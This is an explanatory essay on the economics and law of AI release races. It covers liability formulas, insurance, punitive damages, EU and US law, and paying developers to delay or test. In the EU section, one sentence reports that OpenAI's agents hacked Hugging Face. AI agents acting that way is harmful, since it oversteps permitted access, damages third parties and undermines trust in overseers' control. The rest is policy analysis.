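It may seem obvious that a developer should pay for all the harm it does. Choi and colleagues show that full payment makes a developer too cautious if it keeps only part of the benefit. In the one-firm model, immediate release is worth (1 − p)(1 + δ) − pL to the firm and (1 − p)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − pD to society. If D is 1 + C times L, the second expression is exactly 1 + C times the first. The same is true of the payoffs from testing first. Every option is then worth 1 + C times as much to society as to the firm, so both rank the options in the same order. The right liability is therefore

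L = D/(1 + C).

In Alder's case, C is 2 and D is 6, so L should be 2, or $200 million. Alder receives a third of the benefit from a safe system and should pay a third of the harm from an unsafe one. The next table shows how Alder would behave at three levels of strict liability.

| Alder pays | Releases at once if the risk is below | Tests first if the risk is | Drops the system if the risk is above |
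|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 million | 56% | 56–83% | 83% |
| $200 million | 38% | 38–71% | 71% |
| $600 million | 17% | 17–45% | 45% |

The middle row is also the best policy for society. If Alder had to pay the full $600 million, it would drop a system with a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, because it would expect to lose $21 million by testing and then releasing it. Yet the same plan is worth $69 million to society, so users would lose a worthwhile system.

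Courts normally try to compensate victims in full, and they have no reason to ask how much other people gained from the product. Under the formula, by contrast, Alder's victims would recover only a third of their losses unless someone else, such as a public fund, paid the rest. Alder's expected bill would also be correct if victims could win full compensation in only a third of cases, but nobody could rely on the success rate being exactly that.

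### The right bill may not stop a race

With two firms, the formula makes the release date that maximises their joint profit the same as the best date for society. But it doesn't stop either firm from trying to take customers from the other.

In the base example in which Alder and Birch both rushed, each had a 55 percent chance of an unsafe system, an accident cost $100 million, and going first was worth $16 million. Suppose the total harm from an accident is $300 million and users' benefit is $200 million. The formula then gives L = 1, which is the $100 million the firms already pay. At that level both firms still rush, although waiting would earn them $10 million more between them and make society $30 million better off.

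Raising L far enough would stop the race. With a perfect test, a firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait if

L > (1 − p + G)/p,

which is about 1.11 here. A firm that expects its rival to rush bears only half the loss, so it waits only if

L > (1 − p + 2G)/p,

or about 1.40.

| An accident costs a firm | Expected first-period loss from releasing alone | What Alder and Birch do |
|---:|---:|---|
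| $100 million | $10 million | Both rush |
| $120 million | $21 million | Both rush or both wait |
| $150 million | $37.5 million | Both wait |

If the total harm were $600 million, the formula would set liability at $200 million, which is enough on its own to end this race. The gap matters when an accident is bad enough to make waiting worthwhile but not much worse.

Raising liability above the formula also affects developers that aren't in a race. If a firm without a rival had to pay $140 million instead of $100 million, and its test detected 80 percent of unsafe systems, it would abandon a system with an 80 percent chance of being unsafe. Testing that system and releasing it if it passed would have been worth $12 million to society. A court could avoid this loss by charging more only when a firm released early to beat a rival, but it would have to determine why the firm chose its date.

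*Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine 2013) argues that this kind of competition may justify punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. Punitive damages aren't necessary in the example with $300 million of harm, since $140 million is less than half of full compensation. But if firms kept the whole benefit of their systems and an accident did $100 million of harm, the formula would set liability at $100 million and the firms would still race. A court would have to award $140 million to be sure of stopping them.

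Higher liability can't make firms release sooner when they are already waiting too long. If Alder and Birch are each delaying so that the other will take the first risk, higher liability gives both another reason to wait.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability can't cost a firm more than it owns. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of damage treats that accident exactly like one costing $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

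Suppose again that there is no rival, the risk is 55 percent and the legal bill is $200 million, but Alder has only $50 million to lose. Alder now expects to make $62.5 million by releasing immediately and $39.5 million by testing first. It will skip the test as long as it has less than about $102 million, and a larger award would not change that. A big company can create the same problem deliberately by releasing a risky system through a small subsidiary.

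Shavell finds that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution takes effort worth $5 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 20 to 10 percent. Under strict liability, a firm takes the precaution only if it has more than $50 million to lose, because it may have to pay even after taking care. Under negligence, the threshold is $25 million, because a firm that takes care owes nothing. This ranking may not apply to AI testing, because most safety tests cost money, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money instead of effort.

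The leading developers can pay for ordinary accidents but not for a disaster that did trillions of dollars of damage, especially since much of their stock market value would vanish the day it happened. No court would be left to enforce liability after a disaster that killed everyone.

### Harms that are hard to trace and courts that are slow

A victim also has to show which system caused the harm. Someone who loses her savings to a convincing fake phone call may never find the swindler, let alone the model that produced the voice. If victims can trace only a quarter of the harm, a liability of $200 million costs the developer $50 million on average. Courts could in principle multiply each award by four, but juries would have to know how many victims never sued, and a poorer developer could not pay the larger awards.

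Late payment further reduces what liability costs a firm. Suppose Alder pays $140 million, the amount that should end the race, but pays it eight years after the accident. If Alder discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the award is worth only $65 million to it on the day of release. The court would have to award about $300 million to have the same effect. Interest on the award can make up for the delay, but it doesn't solve another problem, which is that the executives who chose the release date may have left by the time Alder pays.

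Tracing harm is easier when a developer keeps logs of how people use its system and has to disclose them. It is much harder when anyone can download the weights and run the model privately, so liability is weakest for releases that a developer can't reverse.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

Firms pay an insurance premium before release, while a court award comes much later. But firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses the buyer would never have borne. Under a negligence rule, nobody in his model buys insurance, because a careful firm owes nothing.

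If the law requires Alder to insure the full $200 million, a fair premium for immediate release at a 55 percent risk is $110 million. If the system passes a test, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 20 percent and the premium falls to $39 million. Although Alder has only $50 million, it would now lose $20 million by releasing immediately and gain $23 million by testing first, the same as a firm that could pay in full.

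This works only if the insurer knows whether Alder ran the test properly. If the insurer charges the same yearly premium either way, testing costs Alder a period's profit and saves it nothing. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) concludes more generally that compulsory insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but weakens the incentive to be careful when they can't. He adds that requiring firms to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets may shut out poorer firms whose activities are worth allowing.

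Insurers of AI face an additional difficulty because rival systems may share the same fault. In the earlier example, Alder's and Birch's systems were unsafe at the same time in 30 percent of cases when their risks were independent, and in 50 percent when the systems were similar. An insurer covering both firms would expect the same average payout either way, but with similar systems it would more often have to pay both claims at once, so it would need larger reserves. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to estimate premiums. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

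If liability is too low to stop a race to deploy AI, insurance won't stop it either, because even perfectly priced insurance makes a firm pay only what it owes under liability law.

### A shared pool, as for nuclear plants

The United States faced the problem of uninsurable harm when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each plant operator buys about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor to a shared pool. The two layers total about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to provide more.

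A similar pool for AI could pay victims much more than one small developer could. But it might make a race worse by removing both firms' financial reason to wait. In the base example, Alder expected to lose $10 million in the first period if it released alone. If Alder and Birch split every accident bill equally, Alder would pay only half the cost of its own accident, and would expect to gain $17.5 million. If Birch released first, Alder would expect to contribute $27.5 million whether or not it released too.

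Basing each developer's contributions on its own tests and accidents would avoid this, but the pool would then need the same information as an insurer. The members could also monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. But electricity companies in different regions seldom compete for customers, and AI developers would be less willing to let rivals inspect an unreleased model.

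A liability cap also affects when firms deploy. Once a system's possible harm exceeds the cap, increasing that harm doesn't add to the developer's liability, just as if the developer had run out of money.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could pay, so ordinary compensation doesn't cover it. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

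Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion from the developer after the disaster. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident. If the court adds $10 billion to the award for that accident, the developer's expected payment rises by the same $100 million, so the developer has to take the risk of disaster into account when it chooses a release date.

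The example also shows why the proposal is controversial. The punitive award is 500 times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. And $10 billion would bankrupt all but the largest developers, which is partly why Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. According to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February, the required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

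Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the large risk. If Alder used a filter that halved the chance of the $20 million accident but didn't make the disaster less likely, its expected punitive bill would fall to $50 million and the public would be less likely to get a useful warning. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set the highest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention also makes the disaster less likely. That aim is sensible, but a court would need to understand the causes of a disaster well enough to identify those accidents.

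Other lawyers, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, give liability a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. This argument is convincing for harms that courts can trace and developers can pay for, but for the worst disasters it depends on judges and juries making estimates that regulators also find very difficult.

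### What happened to medical implants

The best evidence on a sudden increase in liability comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. The patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek's polymer. Makers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business but a large legal risk, so many stopped selling to implant makers.

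*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants, whose failures might have reduced demand. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices after 1990 (Gans quotes 35 percent from the published version). The fall began immediately and grew as more suppliers withdrew. It was larger for US firms than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. That difference makes it less likely that worried patients caused the whole decline.

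Congress exempted the suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Patenting didn't rise above its earlier path, as it might have if firms had only postponed their inventions. Approvals of new implants by the Food and Drug Administration had fallen too. So the firms appear to have abandoned some products instead of delaying them until they were safer. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more.

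Galasso and Luo did not measure how many injuries the missing devices would have caused, so their study can't show whether the public was better or worse off. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, finds that lawsuits against device makers reduced the number of new devices in the affected categories but not the firms' patenting, and that the makers seem to have developed safer devices afterwards. Two older studies they review found that more liability was associated with more research on average, because firms also invest in making products safer.

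The difference may lie in who faced the lawsuits. A device maker can redesign its device, but DuPont could protect itself only by refusing to sell. Companies that build medical or legal services on someone else's AI model could be in the same position as the implant makers. If they are too small to pay damages, victims will sue the model's developer, which may decide that hospitals aren't worth the risk and stop serving them while still serving everyone else. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

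The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that courts find new products harder to judge than old ones, and may punish an unfamiliar risk even when the product is safer overall. If a self-driving car prevented ten ordinary crashes and caused one unusual one, its maker might still lose in court.

### What European law changes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). A developer planning to release shortly after the deadline therefore had a reason to release before it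 and stay under the old rules.

Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused their loss, but the directive helps with the tracing problem. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents hacked it, because Hugging Face is not an individual and because OpenAI had not put the agents on the market.

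The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence can make a release later or earlier. If Alder skips a good test that already exists, it can't use the defence for any fault the test would have found, so it has a strong reason to run the test. But it pays nothing for faults the test misses, so it may release a system that it would have dropped under full strict liability.

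Now suppose no test exists yet, but researchers will publish one next period. If Alder releases immediately, nobody could have discovered the fault, so Alder owes nothing. At a risk of 55 percent, it expects to earn $90 million over the two periods, compared with $45 million if it waits for the test. The defence therefore gives Alder a financial incentive to release before anyone knows how to find the fault.

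The directive limits this reward. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* explains that the relevant knowledge includes what emerges while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would lose the defence once researchers could find the fault, so it would have to repair or withdraw the model. If a company sells a copy that customers run themselves and then stops updating it, the company's control may end much sooner. Member states can also disallow the defence, so different rules may apply to the same model in neighbouring countries.

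The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by giving victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and by letting courts presume in some cases that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and individuals whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive, still depend on each country's negligence law.

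### Proposals in the United States

US liability law differs from state to state. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses: victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. Product liability may partly address these weaknesses. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her son 15 months earlier. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

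Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. This protection would reduce L and so make an early release more attractive. The duty of care in the Senate's 2026 draft could have given courts a standard for judging negligence, depending on whether victims could sue under it.

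A 2025 bill in Rhode Island came close to the strict liability that Weil favours. Even a careful developer would have had to pay for injuries its system caused to people other than the user, if a human who behaved the same way would have been at fault. California took a smaller step in January 2026, when it barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI system acted on its own.

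Another California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection from injury claims if an approved private body had certified their systems, which would have given them a reason to wait for the certificate. In the example with a 55 percent risk, complete protection after a passed test would raise the value of waiting from $23 million to $45 million. Complete protection would also remove the developer's reason to look for faults the certifier had missed.

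## Could governments pay firms to wait?

Paying a firm to wait works only if the payment exceeds the extra profit the firm expects from releasing early.

### How large would the payment have to be?

In the base example, Alder and Birch both rush, although they would earn more together by waiting. The payments below are new calculations using Choi and colleagues' formulas, not estimates from their paper. A firm that releases early while the other waits expects to lose $10 million in the first period (E = −0.10), but going first is worth $16 million (G = 0.16).

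- If Birch waits, Alder gains E + G = 0.06, or $6 million, by rushing.
- If Birch rushes, the firms share the first-period loss, so Alder gains E/2 + G = 0.11, or $11 million, by rushing too.

A payment of just over $6 million per firm therefore makes joint waiting an equilibrium, but a firm that expects its rival to rush will still rush. A payment of just over $11 million per firm makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Paying both firms costs about $12 million at the lower rate and $22 million at the higher one.

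The government can get the stronger result at the lower price by making each firm's payment depend on what its rival does. It promises each firm slightly more than $6 million if both wait, and slightly more than $11 million if only that firm waits. Both firms then wait, so the government never has to pay the larger sum.

The next table shows the two amounts, in millions of dollars, for other first-mover shares and correlations. Where the first amount is zero, firms race only because they fear their rival, and the government would stop the race at no cost by promising to compensate any firm that waits and gets beaten.

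| First mover's share k | Correlation c | Payment needed if the rival waits | Payment needed if the rival rushes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.84 | 0.8 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.73 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four rows assume a 55 percent chance that a system is unsafe. In the example with a 12 percent chance and an accident costing nine times one period's profit, the amounts rise to $14 million and $24 million.

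The payment a firm needs to wait depends on how large it thinks the risk is. If both firms in the base example put the risk at 10 percent, each would need about $115 million to wait, even if it knew the other would wait too. This payment is more than a whole period's profit. The government cannot observe these beliefs, so it must either offer every firm enough to persuade an optimistic one or let the optimistic firms go ahead, and those may be the firms it most wants to slow down.

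Converting these fractions into dollars takes several guesses. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, while a report in August had put it at just over $40 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At these rates, the two companies together would take in $13–17 billion in 45 days. Suppose 20 to 50 percent of that is left after the cost of serving customers, and between a quarter and all of the remainder depends on having the newest model. One period's profit in the economic model, which is what a firm earns with the whole market to itself, then corresponds to $0.6–8.3 billion. The payment would be between $40 million and $900 million per firm per release.

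If four developers each released a model every two months, the yearly cost would be between $1 billion and $22 billion. Even the low figure is about ten times what the House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given the federal testing body.

Paying firms to wait costs much more if they are competing for lasting leadership rather than the profit from one release. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the paper's illustrative calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The formulas imply that arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's value by about 2.5 percent through better odds alone. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, offsetting that gain would cost about $31 billion a month. The model concerns the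 speed of development, not the release date, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed race. The figure illustrates how much the required payment depends on what firms think they are competing for.

Investors have bet on more than one release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

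### What form could the reward take?

Cash is the simplest reward, because the government can fix the amount and pay only after the firm has waited. A tax credit does the same for a profitable company, but a company with large losses, such as OpenAI, would get nothing from one unless the government paid out the unused part.

The government could also supply computing power for safety work during the wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that devotes half of its computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Any extra safety work must take computing from the other two uses. Government computing would provide another source, but the laboratory could use it to replace the 5 percent it already devotes to safety and move its own chips to capability research. A grant would have to require the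 laboratory to keep using as much of its own computing for safety as before, which inspectors would find hard to check. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research.

Favoring safety-tested models in government purchasing costs the public little if the government was going to buy a model anyway. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is within the range calculated above. Allowing only models that have completed a safety test to compete for such contracts would reward developers for waiting. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds that a subsidy for each use of a model raises deployment, so making access cheaper for all models, tested or not, would strengthen the reason to release.

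Drug regulation offers precedents for rewarding firms with longer patents. Companies usually patent a drug before they test it on people, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a US company can recover half the time it spent on clinical trials and all the time the FDA spent on review. The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent protection after approval. Six years of trials and one of review would add four years to the patent.

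This restores only part of the loss, and firms still appear to avoid slow projects. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* that companies did less research on cancers whose trials take longest. Lost selling time evidently affects firms' choices, which supports compensating them for it. But extra time at the end of a product's life is worth little to an AI developer. If a model's revenue halves every three months, 45 days of sales two years after launch earn less than half a percent of what the first 45 days did.

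Since 1997, US law has also given six months of extra market protection to companies that test a drug on children at the FDA's request. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li et al., 2007) estimated the net gain for nine drugs. The median was $134 million, but results ranged from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $508 million. Because the extension is the same length for every drug, it pays the most to companies with bestselling drugs, whatever the tests cost.

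The FDA rewards companies with priority review vouchers for certain new treatments, including those for neglected tropical diseases. Each voucher entitles its holder to a review of a different drug in about six months instead of ten. Companies can sell the vouchers and have done so for between $67.5 million and $350 million. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development, although companies told the office that vouchers had influenced their decisions. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics earned a voucher with miltefosine, a drug that India had approved in 2002, and sold the voucher for $125 million.

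An AI voucher would be worth nothing unless there were a compulsory review for it to shorten, and the United States had no such review in December 2026. A voucher earned by testing one model carefully could also cause the firm's next model to be tested in a hurry. Moving the next model to the front of the queue without shortening its examination would avoid that.

### Rewards and penalties in a simulated race

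The most direct comparison of rewards with penalties comes from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategy earns more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who either take safety precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them is s times as fast, but has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing its gains.

When the prize is large and close, caution is better for the group as a whole if p, the risk from carelessness, is above 1 − 1/s, where s is how many times as fast careless developers are as careful ones. But carelessness still spreads if p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between these limits, developers need outside pressure to be careful. Below 33 percent, the group does better by taking the risk.

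In the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), cautious developers can reward one another or punish careless ones. A reward speeds up the developer that receives it, perhaps through shared knowledge or staff. A punishment slows down the careless developer, for example through a report to the authorities. Rewarding or punishing also slows down the developer that does it.

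According to the paper's formula, a reward that adds 3 units to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's lets developers who give it compete successfully with careless ones once the risk exceeds about 44 percent, compared with 78 percent without the reward. A sufficiently strong penalty works at any risk from 33 percent up, even if it slows the punisher as much as the punished. In most of the simulations, penalties reduced carelessness at least as much as rewards. The exception was a reward that slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient by much more.

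When risk was low, very effective penalties also stopped developers from taking risks that were worth taking, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high. However, developers in their model tend to stop giving rewards, because a cautious developer does better if it accepts help and gives none. A government paying from taxes would avoid this problem, but it could not speed up a laboratory with money alone, so the results apply only loosely to cash payments.

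Combining payments with penalties may work better than using either alone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that penalising only developers who break a voluntary commitment greatly reduced carelessness in the middle range without suppressing worthwhile risks. A payment scheme could copy this by paying firms that sign up to wait and requiring those that release early to return the money and pay a penalty.

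### Does cheaper computing make developers safer?

A government that offers computing power instead of cash also changes how developers compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a firm's chance of winning the race, while using computing power for safety makes a disaster less likely.

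Three exponents determine the result. Safety rises with safety computing to the power α, performance rises with performance computing to the power β, and safety falls with performance to the power θ. If a firm doubles both kinds of computing, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both one half and the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of safety. At θ = 0.5, doubling both raises that chance to about 91.5 percent. At θ = 1.5, where powerful systems are much harder to make safe, doubling both lowers it to about 88 percent.

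When the firms are identical, the same condition decides whether a general discount on computing helps. The discount makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so a government could not be sure which case it was in.

A very large subsidy to one firm makes a disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy to the same firm can increase the risk. If one firm thinks safety is very hard to achieve and the other thinks it is trivial, it is better to subsidise the first, provided that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But if the firms differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. The more worried firm won't cut its safety spending much when its rival is subsidised, but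 the less worried firm would cut its own if it fell behind.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them. The model has no release date, and its discounts come without conditions. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work examine contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing, which is the version a government would want.

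### What could go wrong?

A government might pay for delays that would have happened anyway. OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 without being offered anything. If half of the delays a government pays for would have happened anyway, each delay that the payments cause costs twice the listed price.

Firms could also invent delays. If Alder expects to finish a model in August, it can announce a June release and collect money for "waiting" until August. It might also split one large update into three small ones and claim three payments. Something similar happened with carbon credits. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that chemical plants produced far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. The government could prevent the crudest form of this abuse by paying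 only for a finished model, after an independent evaluator has received it and run the agreed tests. It would then need the same definition of "finished" as for a waiting period.

Rivals outside the scheme are a harder problem. If a foreign developer, Cedar, is sure to release early, Alder needs the larger payment, and the money buys less safety because Cedar's system reaches the public anyway. Commey (2026) similarly argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model that both attackers and defenders could use delays only those who cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If attackers can find a substitute in two months on average and hospitals need six, withholding the model gives attackers an advantage. Commey adds that this alone does not make release the better choice, since release may also help opportunists and cause irreversible losses.

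The same leakage occurs on a small scale in farm policy. The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers, usually for 10 to 15 years, to keep environmentally sensitive land out of production. Wu (2000), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that farmers brought 20 acres of other land into cultivation for every 100 acres they retired.

Many voters would also object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies not to endanger them. "Pay for delay" is already a term of abuse in the drug industry, where makers of branded drugs have paid generic manufacturers to stay off the market. A charge on early release would give Alder and Birch the same incentive as a payment of equal size, and the public would receive the money. Payments do have two advantages over charges, because a firm with no assets can still respond to a payment and firms are less likely to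 fight one in court. Over time, however, payments attract more firms into a dangerous business, while charges discourage firms from entering.

These objections may explain why the idea has had little support. No government is known to have paid an AI developer to postpone a release. The US government delayed GPT-5.6 by request and suspended Anthropic's models by order. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists four ways to pace a frontier laboratory, none of which is a payment: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research, a lag on the models used for AI research, and a ceiling on risk.

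### Paying for an early trial instead

When each firm is waiting for the other to take the first risk, paying firms to wait makes the problem worse. The subsidy should instead reward the firm that releases first. In the earlier example with similar systems and a mediocre test, Alder and Birch both wait, although they would earn more by releasing together.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the subsidy. If Birch releases, Alder loses $1.2 million by also releasing rather than waiting. If Birch waits, Alder loses $3.7 million by going first. The government could therefore promise each firm just over $1.2 million if both release, and just over $3.7 million if only that firm releases. Both would then release, at a total cost of about $2.5 million. Whether this is in the public's interest depends on how much harm an unsafe system could do, so paying for a limited trial makes more sense than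 paying for a general release. The payment could also persuade a cautious developer to start a trial, which staged approval alone cannot do.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) studies a similar failure in industries such as robotics, where machines improve by learning from data gathered in use. In the paper's model, two firms choose how much capacity to install in each of two periods. If they pool their data, each firm's early machines also make its rival more productive later. Neither firm counts this benefit to its rival, so both install too little in the first period.

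Suppose one more warehouse robot would lose Alder $100,000 this year, but its data would be worth $70,000 next year to Alder and the same to Birch. The robot is worth installing, because the data is worth $140,000 in all, but Alder won't install it without a subsidy of at least $30,000.

Tong and Manea warn that a uniform subsidy for early adoption may not work as intended. If learning stays valuable as data accumulates, pooling data by itself leads firms to install more machines early. If learning levels off quickly, pooling leads firms to install fewer, because a rival's data already provides most of the improvement. Firms that compete for the same customers may also refuse to pool data, since better machines raise everyone's output and push down the price.

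In the model, using machines makes them more productive but not safer, and a firm has a reason to keep productivity data to itself. Alder has a reason to share accident data, though, because an accident at Birch could also damage customers' trust in Alder. A government that pays for an early trial could therefore require the developer to share what it learns about faults and let it keep the rest private. Otherwise, the public would pay for a trial whose results only one firm would see.

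## Can rivals or countries agree to wait?

Alder and Birch would not need a subsidy if each could trust the other to wait. In the base example, both rush and earn $20 million each, when they could have earned $25 million each by testing first. But either firm can easily promise to test first and then rush, and it earns $31 million if its rival keeps the same promise.

### What makes a promise believable?

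Qi adds a stage to the release race in which each firm announces the earliest date it will release. If nobody can punish a firm for releasing sooner, the announcements change nothing. If others can see a broken promise and punish it, both firms can agree on a later date and keep to it. In Qi's worked example, they then release at 2.40 instead of 0.38. A firm without a rival would also release at 2.40, and the outcome is nearly the best for society.

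Qi doesn't calculate how large the punishment must be, but it follows from the paper's payoffs. If both firms release at time 2.40, each gets half the market and earns 0.358. A firm that releases a moment earlier gets 70 percent of the market and earns 0.501. The punishment must therefore take away more than 0.143, or 40 percent of what a firm earns by keeping its word. If the first mover kept 90 percent of the market, the punishment would have to exceed 80 percent. Firms can also hide a skipped test, unlike a release. If outsiders would discover a broken promise only half the time, the punishment would have to be twice as large.

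The punishment for breaking the promise could be a permanent return to racing. Suppose the firms release one model after another. Once the race restarts, each firm earns 0.215 per model. A firm that cheats earns 0.143 more on the current model but 0.143 less on every later one, so it does at least as well by keeping the promise if the later models together matter to it at least as much as the current one. A firm that is running out of money, or thinks the next model will decide the contest, has little reason to cooperate.

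### Can fear of a shared disaster hold two firms back?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. In their model, each firm can change how fast it develops its technology at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm can change, and which is slower than full-speed development.

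There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within the level that safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger until safety knowledge catches up. Development raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's by less. The firms can race by developing at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge.

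Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by about 20 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and firms that get ahead of it face the same yearly risk of disaster however far ahead they are. Profits grow by about 10 percent a year if both firms race, and by about 5 percent if both develop only as fast as safety knowledge advances. Racing is therefore better for both firms if the yearly risk is below 5 percent.

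A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gives up about 10 percentage points of growth if it slows to the safe speed to avoid the danger for a while. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 percent. When firms base their decisions only on how advanced each firm is and how much is known about safety, the paper's formulas give three outcomes.

| Yearly risk beyond the safe level | Can joint pacing last? | Can a permanent race be stable? |
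|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | No | Yes |
| 5–10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | Yes | No |

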